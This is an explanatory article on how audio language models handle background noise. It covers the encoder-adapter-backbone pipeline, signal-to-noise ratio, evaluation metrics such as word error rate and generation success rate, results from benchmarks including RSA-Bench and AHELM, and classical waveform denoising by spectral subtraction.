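# Input denoising and the noise robustness of audio language models

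## How audio language models take in sound, and what counts as noise

An audio language model is a language model that accepts both sound and text as input. A user supplies a recording and a request, such as "transcribe this" or "what is going on here?", and the model writes an answer. Papers abbreviate the name as LALM (large audio language model) or ALLM. *SEE* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives in-car assistants and online meetings as typical uses. Microphones in both settings pick up engines, fans and bystanders along with the speaker, and the model's answers get worse as that noise gets louder.

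Noise robustness is how well a model's answers hold up under such conditions. Input denoising is meant to improve it by removing noise from the recording, or from the numbers the model computes from it, before the noise affects the answer. The main alternative is to retrain the model on noisy recordings so that it can handle them without denoising.

### From waveform to answer

Most current models share one design, which *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides into three parts. An audio encoder turns the recording into a sequence of vectors, an adapter converts those vectors to the format of a language model, and a text model called the language backbone reads them together with the prompt and writes the answer. Audio Flamingo Next, an open model from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, is a typical example. The following paragraphs trace a 30-second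 recording through each step of this model, as described in *Audio Flamingo Next* (Ghosh, Goel and colleagues, 2026).

The recording starts as a waveform, a list of numbers that give the air pressure at the microphone at successive instants. The software converts it to one channel with 16,000 samples per second, so 30 seconds become 480,000 numbers. It then computes a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. It slides a 25-millisecond window along the waveform in steps of 10 milliseconds, measures the energy in 128 frequency bands at each step, and takes the logarithm. The bands follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing by making them narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. For 30 seconds of sound, the spectrogram has about 3,000 columns of 128 values.

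The audio encoder, a descendant of OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, processes the spectrogram in 30-second chunks and outputs one vector for every 20 milliseconds. A pooling step merges neighbouring vectors, leaving 750 per chunk, each 1,280 numbers long and covering 40 milliseconds. The adapter, a small two-layer network, maps each vector to the width of the language backbone, which is 3,584 in the configuration on NVIDIA's *Audio Flamingo Next* model card. The resulting vectors are called audio embeddings, or audio tokens, and are placed in the prompt beside the embeddings of the user's words. The backbone, Qwen2.5-7B, passes the whole sequence through 28 layers and generates the answer token by token. An activation is the vector that a given layer computes for a given moment of the input.

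Nothing in this chain labels noise as noise. If a door slams while someone is speaking, the same few embeddings have to represent both.

Other recent models differ mainly in figures such as the compression rate. *FireRedAudio* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, also starts from a Whisper encoder but compresses further, to one embedding per 80 milliseconds, and uses Qwen3.5-9B as its backbone. The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the combination of encoder, adapter and language model as now familiar. Some models round each vector to the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, but this loses information, so *UALM* (2025) keeps continuous vectors for its input.

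An older design, the cascade, runs a speech recogniser first and passes only its transcript to a text model, so tone of voice and background sounds are lost. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) writes this loss as I(A;Y) − I(T;Y), the information the audio A carries about the correct answer Y minus the information the transcript T carries about it. The difference is close to zero for a factual question but can be large for sarcasm or emotion.

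Studies disagree on which design copes better with noise. Billa added the babble of several talkers to synthetic English speech, at the same power as the speech. A cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on tasks for which a transcript suffices, while the models that took audio directly lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, found the opposite. Their audio language model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, beat a cascade with nearly the same language backbone at every noise level. Its lead in F1, a score for overlap with the correct answer, grew from 0.037 on clean speech to 0.112 when the noise had ten times the power of the speech. The two tests used different languages, noises and models, so either result could be particular to its set-up. The two designs may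 also make different kinds of error. In the examples in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), the speech model often recovered the gist of a request that the recogniser had garbled, but in one case it wrote "rock" when the speaker said "rap".

### Signal-to-noise ratio

Engineers state the level of noise as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the wanted sound relative to the power of the noise, in decibels:

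$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the wanted sound and the noise have equal power. At 10 dB the wanted sound has ten times the power of the noise, and at -10 dB it has one tenth. Power here means the average of the squared samples, which is the square of the root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude.

Experimenters usually make their noisy test recordings themselves, by adding noise to clean ones at a chosen SNR. The function in PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.add_noise*, part of a widely used programming library, computes y = x + a·n, where x is the clean waveform, n the noise and a the factor

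$$a = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert x \rVert^2}{\lVert n \rVert^2} \cdot 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/10}}$$

Suppose the speech has an RMS amplitude of 0.1 and the noise has an RMS amplitude of 0.05. Their powers are 0.01 and 0.0025, a ratio of 4, so adding the noise unchanged gives an SNR of about 6 dB. At -10 dB, the noise must have ten times the power of the speech, so we multiply its amplitude by √(4 × 10) ≈ 6.32, which raises its RMS amplitude to 0.316.

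Mixing at this level can itself distort the audio. Audio software commonly stores samples as numbers between -1 and 1, and the mixture now has an RMS amplitude of about 0.33. If its samples follow a bell curve, roughly one in 400 falls outside that range, or about 40 per second, and saving the mixture to an ordinary audio file cuts those peaks off. Rescaling the mixture before saving it prevents this. The training recipe of *LIFT-SE* (2026), a system for cleaning speech, includes this step.

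An SNR is also an average over the whole recording, so it doesn't show when the noise occurs. Suppose 30 seconds of even speech include a 0.3-second crash with ten times the power of the speech. The SNR is -10 dB during the crash but +10 dB over the whole recording, which looks mild, although the crash may have covered the one word that the question is about. In *Lessons Learned from the URGENT 2024 Speech Enhancement Challenge*, Zhang, Saijo and colleagues (2025) analysed the entries to a speech-cleaning competition and found many difficult recordings among those with an SNR above 10 dB. The systems had the most trouble with overlapping speech, sudden or strong wideband noise, and heavy echo.

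### Additive noise and other distortions

Additive noise is unwanted sound summed with the recording, as in the formula for y above. Anyone who knew n exactly could subtract it to recover the clean speech. A program can come fairly close with steady noise, such as the hum of a fan, by measuring the noise in a pause between words and assuming that it continues unchanged. The noise of a passing lorry, a barking dog or a crowd changes from moment to moment, so a measurement from one pause is out of date a second later. In their SEE paper, Zhang and colleagues point out that early denoisers mainly targeted steady noise, and they link changing noise to "semantic hallucinations" in audio language models.

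Audio can also be degraded in ways other than adding noise to the signal. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested systems on recordings with up to five of seven distortions: additive noise, reverberation, clipping, limited bandwidth, codec loss, packet loss and wind noise. *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2026) kept the same seven.

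Clipping flattens the peaks of the waveform when a sound is too loud for the equipment. Reverberation, or echo, is made up of delayed copies of the speech that bounce off the walls. PyTorch's *audio data augmentation tutorial* simulates it by combining clean speech with a recording of how a room responds to a short impulse. A codec such as MP3 discards detail to make the file smaller. Whole packets go missing on a poor connection, and the LIFT-SE recipe simulates this by deleting 5% to 25% of the recording in 20-millisecond pieces. Each piece is half as long as the stretch of audio covered by one Audio Flamingo Next embedding.

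In all four cases the damage depends on the speech itself, so there is no separate noise recording to subtract and no obvious noise power to put in the denominator of the SNR formula. A method's success against additive noise is therefore weak evidence that it will help with a clipped or echoing recording.

### Masking and lost information

Loud noise hides quieter sound at the same frequency and moment, an effect called masking. If the speech in a spectrogram cell has a tenth of the noise's power, it raises the cell's power by 10% on average, which is 0.4 dB on the logarithmic scale that the encoder receives. Random noise alone makes the cell fluctuate by a few decibels from one column to the next, so the encoder cannot detect from that cell whether a consonant was there. However, speech covers many cells, and some of them stay above the noise, particularly when the noise is changing and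 leaves gaps, so some words remain recognisable even at -10 dB.

No later step can recover what masking has destroyed. By the data processing inequality, the output of a computation on the noisy recording cannot carry more information about the original speech than the recording did. A denoiser or a language backbone can still guess a missing word, and the guess may well be right, but it comes from general knowledge of how people talk, learned in training. Saijo and colleagues call cleaned speech a "hallucination" when its spoken content no longer matches the input. Test designers also have to account for this limit. *Universal Discrete-Domain Speech Enhancement* (2025) combined noise, echo and limited bandwidth in one task, but used a milder bandwidth limit than in its separate bandwidth test. The harsher limit would have left the speech nearly unintelligible and made the problem "ill-posed",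 with no way to single out the correct answer.

Information can also disappear inside the system, after the microphone has captured it. In Jung and Choi's cascades at -10 dB, four text models with 7 to 32 billion parameters kept only 63% to 71% of the F1 score that each reached with the correct text of the question, and the larger models did not clearly keep a larger share. Warning the models in the prompt that the transcript might contain errors barely changed the scores of the two largest and lowered those of the other two. Qwen2.5-Omni, which received the noisy audio directly, scored 0.630, against 0.518 for the cascade with the matching backbone. Less than half of that gap was present on clean speech, which suggests that the recording still held useful information that the transcript had dropped.

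Denoising can help when the model fails to use information that is still in the sound, but it cannot recover information that the noise has completely masked. A denoiser can also remove useful information, such as a faint consonant, along with the hiss.

### Noise depends on the question

To use the formulas above, we must first decide which sound is the signal. For an audio language model, that depends on the user's request. Traffic is noise when the user wants a transcript, but it is the answer when the user asks "what do you hear?". *Focus Then Listen* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines noise as sound that is irrelevant to the user's intent.

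Their measurements show that speech and other sounds each interfere with recognizing the other. Audio Flamingo 3, the predecessor of the model described above, had a word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by the words actually spoken) of 2.18% on speech alone and 27.45% when other sounds had ten times the power of the speech. When the task was to name the background sounds, speech was the noise. The model's mean average precision, a score for detecting which sounds are present, fell from 38.80% on the sounds alone to 27.36% when speech had ten times their power.

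The SEE paper instead uses a fixed list of noises, including white noise, crowds, machines and vehicles, and its method needs separate recordings of the noise. Yin and colleagues object that no such list can be right for every task. This objection matters more for a general assistant than for a system in a car, where users rarely ask about the engine. For example, one of NVIDIA's sample prompts for Audio Flamingo Next asks for both a transcript and the important background sounds, so a denoiser that removed either the speech or those sounds would prevent the model from answering the full request.

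### Where cleaning can happen

Methods for handling noise can act at four points in the processing chain. A waveform denoiser or separator cleans the recording before the model receives it, so it needs no access to the model's internals. A filter between the adapter and the language backbone changes the audio embeddings. Other methods subtract noise-excited components from the activations in deeper layers. Retraining changes the model's weights and leaves the recording unchanged.

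## How robustness is measured and how far noise degrades current models

To compare a denoiser with a filter inside the model, or with retraining, researchers need to measure how well the model copes with noise. Some measures score the model's answers to noisy recordings directly, while others compare those answers with its answers to the clean versions. A method can improve one kind of score while making the other worse.

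### Scoring a set of answers

For transcription, the standard score is the word error rate (WER). With S substituted, D deleted and I inserted words, and N words in the correct transcript, it is

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

An empty transcript has a word error rate (WER) of exactly 100%, because every word is missing. Inserted words can push the rate above 100%, since a model can write any number of them. *RSA-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the speaker says "why fades the lotus of the water" and the model explains the line instead of transcribing it. The reply reproduces five of the seven words in order, omits two and adds 14, so the WER is 16/7, or 228.57%.

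Accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly, and it suits multiple-choice questions and arithmetic. Experimenters have to decide how to treat refusals. *AnchorPrompt* (October 2026), which introduces a method for making models more robust, counts a refusal as a wrong answer at moderate noise levels, but as the desired response when the noise has 100 times the power of the recording or when the whole recording is silent. Under plain accuracy, a model that guesses in those two conditions scores higher than one that says it cannot make out the sound.

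Yin and colleagues used mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks recordings, for naming background sounds. For each kind of sound, such as barking, the tester sorts the recordings from the strongest to the weakest indication by the model. At each recording that actually contains the sound, the tester calculates the share of recordings up to and including that one that contain it. If only two recordings contain barking and they rank first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and their mean, the average precision, is 0.83. The final score is the mean of the average precisions for all kinds of sound.

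Open-ended answers have no single correct wording, so researchers often use a second language model to compare each answer with a reference. In RSA-Bench, GPT-4o-mini scores each answer with a whole number from 0 to 5, giving refusals 0, and the paper reports the scores as percentages. *AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation from Stanford and other institutions, compared a similar judge's scores with human scores on 197 answers. The scores matched exactly on 50.8% of the answers and were within one point on 83.8%. Such a judge is therefore more reliable for an average over many answers than for a single answer.

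Judging models can also have systematic biases. In *Audio Judge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) tested audio language models as judges of speech and found that response length and presentation order both affected the verdicts. If noise makes a model's answers long and rambling, a judge biased toward long answers will understate the damage.

### Comparing noisy answers with clean ones

The generation success rate (GSR) measures how well a model performs on noisy audio compared with clean audio. Two of the main papers on this subject use the name for different quantities.

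In the SEE paper, Zhang, Tian and colleagues describe GSR as accuracy on noisy samples relative to clean inputs. They also write that they measure how far the outputs deviate between clean and noisy conditions, "rather than ground-truth accuracy". Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *EchoDistill*, a paper on retraining, give an explicit formula:

$$\mathrm{GSR} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V} \mathbb{I}\left[\hat{y}_i^{\,\text{noisy}} = \hat{y}_i^{\,\text{clean}}\right]$$

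Here V is the set of questions with valid answers in both conditions, and the sum counts the questions whose two answers match. Both answers come from the treated model. A second measure in the EchoDistill paper, labeled "Noisy", compares the treated model's answers in the noisy condition with the *untreated* model's answers in the clean condition.

Luo and colleagues credit the "Noisy" measure to the SEE paper, and the SEE results fit that reading. The SEE results include GSRs for clean audio, which range from about 77% to nearly 100% depending on the treatment. Comparing a treated model's clean answers with themselves would always give 100%, so the reference was probably the untreated model. GSRs from the two papers should therefore not be compared with each other.

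Neither version measures whether the answers are right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about clean recordings and the same 100 questions about noisy ones, first without treatment and then with it. The table groups the questions by what happened to the answer. For simplicity, no question goes from wrong on clean audio to right on noisy audio.

| | Right both times | Same wrong answer both times | Right on clean audio only | Two different wrong answers | GSR (EchoDistill formula) | Accuracy on noisy audio |
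|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 60 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 70% | 60% |
| Treated | 55 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 85% | 55% |

The treatment raises GSR by 15 points and lowers accuracy by 5. It makes the model more consistent, largely by making it repeat the same mistakes. Even a program that always answers "B" has a GSR of 100%. Using the untreated model's clean answers as the reference doesn't remove the problem. That model got 80 of 100 questions right on clean audio. If the treated model repeats 55 of those right answers and all 20 wrong ones, agreement rises from 70% to 75% while accuracy falls to 55%. Luo and colleagues also found GSR and accuracy moving in opposite directions in practice when testing SEEN, the SEE paper's own treatment.

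Two other measures expose what went wrong in the example. The clean-audio cost is the performance that a treatment loses on recordings that had no noise. The untreated model scored 80% on clean audio and the treated one 65%, so the cost is 15 points. The share of the gap recovered compares the gain on noisy audio with the accuracy that noise took away in the first place:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{treated noisy} - \text{untreated noisy}}{\text{untreated clean} - \text{untreated noisy}}$$

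In the example, the treatment recovers (55 − 60)/(80 − 60), or −25%, of the gap. A treatment that raised noisy accuracy to 65% would have recovered 25%. The measure becomes unstable when noise does little harm. If the gap is only two points, one extra point of accuracy counts as 50% recovery, even though it could easily be chance.

### Controls

The most basic control is to run the same model on the same noisy recordings without denoising. A new denoiser may beat an old one and still give worse results than no denoising, as RSA-Bench found with several standard denoisers.

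A test also needs a margin of error, calculated from paired answers. Suppose a model answers 300 noisy questions, the number Zhang, Tian and colleagues used for each multiple-choice task, and scores 60% without treatment and 63% with it. If we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% margin on the difference is about ±8 points. But both versions answered the same questions, and most of their answers probably agree. If the treatment corrected 25 answers and spoiled 16, the difference depends only on those 41 questions, and the margin shrinks to about ±4 points. The interval still runs from about −1 to +7 points, so 300 questions are too few to confirm a three-point gain.

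Luo and colleagues compute paired intervals with a bootstrap. They randomly draw questions from the test, with replacement, to form a new set of the same size, then recalculate the difference. They repeat this 5,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They draw noisy recordings from the same clean source as a group, because these aren't independent. The intervals reflect variation from the choice of questions, but not from retraining the model.

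A third control tests whether the model needs the recording. Experimenters keep the question and replace the matching audio with silence, random audio or shuffled audio. Any accuracy that remains did not come from the matching audio. Luo and colleagues ran all three versions on Qwen2.5-Omni at -10 dB, and most of its accuracy remained.

### Questions that need no listening

In *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation*, López, Kesiraju and Luque (2025) gave three text-only language models the questions and answer options from three audio benchmarks to measure how well they could score without the audio. On MMAU, which both the SEE and EchoDistill papers use, random guessing would score 25.7%. Google's gemma-3-27B-it scored 48.3%, higher than the published result for Qwen-Audio-Chat (43.1%), an older model that did receive the audio. The wording may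 give the answer away, or one option may be the most common answer to that type of question.

Scores under noise therefore need to be compared with scores obtained without the recording. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 68.2% on the same questions with clean audio. If noise reduced that to 48.3%, the model would have kept 71% of its accuracy but done no better than gemma-3-27B-it did without audio. The comparison is somewhat unfair because gemma-3-27B-it is much larger. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is closer in size and from the same family as the tested model, scored only 34.8% without audio. The best baseline is the tested model itself with the recording replaced, as in the control above.

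The margin by which text-only models beat guessing varied with the benchmark. On MMAR, which mixes speech, music and other sounds, gemma-3-27B-it scored 35.8%, compared with 33.0% for guessing. Models would thus be less able to answer a noise test built on MMAR from the text alone.

López and colleagues also kept the audio fixed and changed the text in ways that should not matter. Kimi-Audio's accuracy on MMAU ranged from 58.9% to 71.1% across the 24 possible orders of the four answer options. Rewording the wrong options had the largest effect, with Audio Flamingo 2's accuracy ranging from 27.1% to 63.0%. Length may be part of the reason, since the reworded options were usually longer. The longest option was correct for 45.05% of questions, but three of the four models chose it more than half the time.

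A proposed metric, the correctness rate, captures this instability by counting a question only if the model answers every version of it correctly. With a mixture of changes to the text, Audio Flamingo 3 averaged 69.7% accuracy on MMAU but had a correctness rate of 45%. Some of these swings are larger than the effect of any plausible denoiser, so a fair test must use the same wording and option order for the clean, noisy and treated recordings.

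### How RSA-Bench makes its noisy recordings

RSA-Bench, published in January 2026, is one of the broadest tests of noise on audio language models. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested eleven models on six tasks:

- transcribing read speech
- recognising the speaker's gender
- recognising the speaker's emotion
- solving spoken arithmetic problems
- answering questions about spoken passages
- following spoken instructions

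The noise comes from four scenes: Pasture (cows, dogs, hens and sheep), Extreme Weather (rain, wind, thunder and wind chimes), Classroom (a ticking clock, coughing, typing and drinking) and Outdoors (children playing, birdsong, a stream and footsteps on grass). For each scene, the team added one, two, three or four noise recordings to the clean speech, repeating short ones and cutting long ones to fit. Including the clean version, each speech recording appears in 17 conditions, for a total of more than 100,000 samples.

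The paper's description leaves the loudness of the noise uncertain. It first defines a scaling factor for each noise source, the root-mean-square amplitude of the speech divided by that of the noise. Multiplying the noise by this factor gives it the same power as the speech. If the sources are unrelated, their powers add, so K sources have K times the power of the speech and the signal-to-noise ratio is

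$$\mathrm{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{K}$$

One noise source gives an SNR of 0 dB, two give -3 dB, three give about -4.8 dB and four give about -6 dB. But the paper then says that the experiments fix the scaling factor at 1. This may mean that the target ratio of speech to noise was 1, which agrees with the calculation above. Taken literally, it means that the team added each noise at its file's original level. In that case, the SNR varies between recordings, and the number of sources is only a rough guide to the amount of noise.

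The last step limits the mixture to values between -1 and 1, so some of the loudest samples may contain clipping as well as noise. The code and data are public, so anyone can measure the actual levels.

### What RSA-Bench found

The table gives the Outdoors results for Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni-Flash, the model with the lowest WER in the benchmark's Classroom and Pasture scenes. All figures are percentages. Higher is better except for WER.

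| Task | Clean | 1 source | 2 sources | 3 sources | 4 sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (WER) | 1.72 | 5.70 | 48.41 | 259.56 | 557.20 |
| Gender | 95.92 | 92.53 | 91.33 | 88.35 | 88.94 |
| Emotion | 47.20 | 34.10 | 33.56 | 33.41 | 34.10 |
| Spoken mathematics | 91 | 63 | 40 | 18 | 5 |
| Spoken questions | 80.98 | 80.83 | 81.03 | 75.74 | 73.53 |
| Spoken instructions | 82.60 | 70.20 | 58.40 | 41.40 | 17.80 |

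Accuracy in spoken mathematics fell from 91% to 5%, while accuracy in gender recognition fell by only seven points. With four Outdoors sources, none of the eleven models scored above 6% in mathematics. The test has about 100 arithmetic problems, so a score of 5% has a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 11%. This is precise enough to show that accuracy collapsed, but not to rank the lowest-scoring models.

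Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that noise damages reasoning much more than perception. But the tasks also differ in how much of the speech they require, which could explain the results more simply. Almost any second of a voice indicates whether the speaker is a man or a woman, and a guess is right about half the time. An arithmetic problem such as "what's 33.4 minus 32.56" depends on every digit. If a problem depends on five words and the model has an 80% chance of recognising each, it gets all five only 33% of the time, however well it can subtract.

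The results on spoken questions support this second explanation. The paper classes these questions as reasoning, yet Qwen3-Omni lost only 7.45 points on them with four sources, less than it lost on emotion. A passage can mention a fact more than once, and some answers may be common knowledge. For example, one question asks how long Martin Luther's Theses took to spread through Germany, which a model might be able to answer without the recording.

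Some of the other results probably reflect something besides noise. With a single Classroom noise source, the WER of Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal rose only from 1.67% to 2.32%, but its emotion score fell by about half, from 49.92 to 23.91. The emotion score then stayed almost level as more sources were added. Most of the other models show a similar immediate drop. If the cause were noise that hid the tone of voice but hardly affected the words, the score should keep falling as the noise gets louder. A difference in prompts or scoring between the clean and noisy runs would better explain the pattern.

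The instruction scores of SALMONN, a model from 2023, are also odd. They fell only from 58.40 to 54.60 with four Outdoors sources, which the paper presents as resilience. In the same condition, SALMONN solved none of the arithmetic problems and had a WER of 509.11%. A model that cannot transcribe speech is unlikely to be following spoken instructions, so the score may come from the prompt or the judge. A run with silent audio would have shown whether it does.

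Accuracy also varied widely between scenes. With three sources, Qwen3-Omni solved 72% of the arithmetic problems in Classroom, 44% in Pasture, 29% in Extreme Weather and 18% in Outdoors. Zhang, Lin and colleagues attribute this to the types of sound in each scene. Ticking and typing leave gaps in which the speech can be heard, rain covers all frequencies continuously, and children's laughter occupies the same frequencies as speech. These explanations are plausible, and the effect of gaps agrees with what we know about masking. But if the team did not equalise the noise levels, the Classroom sounds may simply have been quieter, and the ranking of the scenes may partly reflect loudness.

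The appendix is worth checking against the main tables. For example, it lists SALMONN's WER in Extreme Weather as 67.26 with two sources and 1.70 with three. The main table gives 170.19 for three sources, so 1.70 is evidently a ratio rather than a percentage.

### Error rates above 500%

Qwen3-Omni's WER of 557% with four Outdoors sources means that its transcripts contained at least 4.5 extra words for every word spoken, since substitutions and deletions together can contribute at most 100%. According to Zhang, Lin and colleagues, models under heavy noise ignored the instruction to transcribe and produced conversation or gibberish instead.

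A minority of such replies can dominate the average. Suppose nine out of ten transcripts have a WER of 50%, and the tenth consists of 500 words of chatter in response to a ten-word sentence. The tenth has a WER of about 5,000%, which brings the average to about 545%. A model with an average of 557% could therefore still transcribe about half the words correctly in most cases. Above 100%, the score of an empty transcript, differences between models mostly reflect how much they write when they fail. A median, or a separate count of replies that are not transcripts, would be more informative.

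Several models also had high WERs on clean speech: 23.32% for Qwen2.5-Omni, 23.78% for Qwen-Omni-Turbo and 50.01% for GPT-4o-mini-audio. These figures are hard to explain as recognition errors, because in AHELM, whose tests ran between February and June 2025, Qwen2.5-Omni and GPT-4o mini Audio had WERs of only 5.7% and 5.2% on a different set of clean English recordings.

Extra text around the transcript is a likely cause. *AHELM* describes how Qwen2-Audio, when told to respond with only the transcript, began its reply with "The speech is in English, saying". Those six words add 30 percentage points to the WER of a 20-word sentence, even if the transcript is perfect. A model may also answer or refuse the speaker instead of transcribing. The rise from 50.01% to 118.39% for GPT-4o-mini-audio in Outdoors thus combines the effect of noise with a failure to follow the prompt that already occurred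 on clean speech.

### How performance changes with the noise level

A sweep repeats the same test at a series of signal-to-noise ratios to show where performance starts to fail. In *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Omni and a version of Audio Flamingo 3 that writes out its reasoning, adding white noise at 20, 10, 0, -10 and -20 dB. Both models' performance stayed steady down to 0 dB and then dropped steeply.

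Zhang, Tian and colleagues found an earlier turning point in a sweep from 30 to -10 dB, published in January 2026. For all three of their models, GSR began to fall faster below about 10 dB. Both results can be right, because GSR counts every changed answer, even a switch from one wrong answer to another, and so can fall while accuracy holds steady. The SEE team used crowd, machine and traffic noise as well as white noise.

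Later tests are consistent with mild damage at 10 dB. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (August 2026) found that white noise at this level had little effect on the overall WER of the speech recognisers it examined, though strong echo raised the WER of some.

The damage also depends on the language. *PolySpeech-100* (June 2026) tested four open models under five acoustic conditions in three groups of languages. Noise generally hurt the models more than changes in speaking speed did. One model, Fun-Audio-Chat, lost over 12% of its accuracy in noise, and the paper suggests that its audio encoder is less stable on unfamiliar speech sounds. Most of the tests in this section use English, so they may understate the problem for speakers of other languages.

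All these sweeps add noise to clean recordings by computer. Real speakers raise their voices in a noisy room, and their microphones pick up echo along with the noise. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (July 2026) comes closer to these conditions by testing transcription with background music, crowd chatter, traffic and overlapping conversations. But natural recordings usually have no matching clean version, so researchers cannot calculate GSR or the share of the gap recovered.

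Mousavi and colleagues also examined the reasoning the models wrote before each answer. A judging model rated from 1 to 5 how closely the reasoning for a damaged recording matched the reasoning for the clean one. On MMAU, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 4.44 with mild noise at 20 dB. It still scored 3.57 at -20 dB, where the recording is close to pure noise, and 3.65 with complete silence. The model was evidently describing sounds that were no longer there, perhaps inferring them from the question. Qwen2.5-Omni more often replied that it could detect no sound. This is better behaviour, but it lowered the model's consistency score, which fell to 2.35 on animal recordings in silence.

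In another test, the team silenced random pieces of each recording. Both models remained stable until about 60% of the sound was gone. Evidently, many of the questions can be answered with only a fragment of the recording, or none of it.

### Transcription in noise: AHELM

AHELM compares how well commercial models transcribe speech in noise. It tested 14 audio language models on read English with white or environmental noise at three levels. It also tested three cascades that combine a dedicated speech recogniser with GPT-4o. The scores date from the first half of 2025.

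| System | WER on noisy speech |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025 preview) | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe + GPT-4o | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe + GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 4.9% |
| Whisper-1 + GPT-4o | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 10.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio Instruct (7B) | 39.9% |
| GPT-4o Audio (December 2024 preview) | 45.1% |
| GPT-4o Audio (October 2024 preview) | 82.2% |

The three cascades ranked second, third and fifth out of 17 systems. This adds to the evidence for cascades from Billa's experiments, but only for transcription. Jung and Choi found the opposite when they scored answers to questions, so their result doesn't conflict with this one.

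The results at the bottom of the table may again depend partly on the prompts. The December 2024 version of GPT-4o Audio transcribed clean English from another dataset with a WER of 3.9%, so it can transcribe. Noise may have prevented it from recognising the words, or may have made it more likely to write something other than a transcript. The average WER does not show which of these happened, and a denoiser is designed to fix only the first.

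### Irrelevant audio disturbs text reasoning

In the tests so far, the model needed the recording to answer. *When Silence Matters* (Li, Lin and Lee, 2025) instead added irrelevant audio to written questions in arithmetic, science and general knowledge. The audio was five seconds of silence, five seconds of quiet white noise, or a recording of an everyday sound.

Accuracy fell only slightly, but many individual answers changed. The team measured these changes with an influence rate, the share of questions whose answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B solved 79.15% of the arithmetic problems both without audio and with five seconds of silence, but the influence rate was 10.16%, so about 5% of the answers became wrong and another 5% became right. Phi-4-multimodal was less stable. On the science questions, white noise lowered its accuracy from 78.84% to 74.40%,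 with an influence rate of 16.55%.

Much of the disturbance seems to come from the presence of audio, whatever it contains. Replacing silence with white noise flipped only 5.7% of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's arithmetic answers between right and wrong, while adding silence where there had been no audio flipped 10.16%. Silence is therefore not a perfectly neutral control, and a careful experiment would also include a run with no audio. Similarly, a denoiser that turned irrelevant noise into perfect silence would not fully restore the answers the model gives to text alone.

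These results may also help explain why accuracy collapsed on spoken mathematics in RSA-Bench. When arithmetic problems were given as text, white noise reduced Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy by only half a percentage point, from 79.15% to 78.62%. This suggests that a model can still calculate in the presence of noise, and that most of the loss in RSA-Bench came from failing to recognise words and digits. The comparison is indirect, because the noise was quiet and RSA-Bench tested different models.

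Longer silence, louder noise and more randomness in generating the answer all increased the disturbance, while larger models were less affected. Li and colleagues tried instructing the models to focus on the useful input, but this had little consistent effect. Generating eight answers to each question and taking the most common one cut Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's influence rate under silence from 10.16% to 4.32% and raised its accuracy to 85.29%, but took more computation.

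## How standard denoisers clean a waveform

A waveform denoiser takes in a noisy recording and outputs a cleaner one of the same length. The SEE paper tested a method based on the Fourier transform, one based on wavelets, and two neural networks, SEGAN and "DFL". RSA-Bench tested noisereduce, RNNoise, DeepFilterNet and a program it calls Audio-Denoising. Engineers designed most of these for human listeners, in uses such as phone calls and hearing aids.

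### The short-time Fourier transform

Many denoisers first split the recording by time and frequency with the short-time Fourier transform (STFT). The STFT cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and computes the strength (magnitude) of each frequency in each window and its position in its cycle (phase). The result is a grid with one cell for each window and frequency, and the power of a cell is its magnitude squared. An audio encoder's spectrogram comes from the same kind of grid but drops the phase, which a denoiser needs to turn the grid back into a waveform.

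*Suppression of Acoustic Noise in Speech Using Spectral Subtraction* (Boll, 1979) used windows of 256 samples, or 32 milliseconds at 8,000 samples per second. Each window starts halfway through the previous one and fades in and out smoothly. The overlapping fades add up to one, so adding the windows together restores the recording if the denoiser changes nothing.

### Spectral subtraction

Boll's method measures the average noise at each frequency over about a third of a second without speech. It subtracts each average from every cell at that frequency, replaces negative results with zero, and rebuilds the waveform with the original noisy phase.

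Boll subtracted magnitudes, while Berouti, Schwartz and Makhoul (1979) described a version that subtracts powers. Suppose a cell has a noisy power of 10 and the noise estimate is 6. Subtracting powers leaves 4. Amplitude is the square root of power, so the program multiplies the cell by √(4/10) ≈ 0.63. A cell with a noisy power of 5 would be left with −1, but power can't be negative, so the program sets it to zero or to a small positive value called a floor. Subtracting magnitudes reduces the first cell more. It leaves √10 − √6 ≈ 0.71, which is a gain of 0.71/√10 ≈ 0.23.

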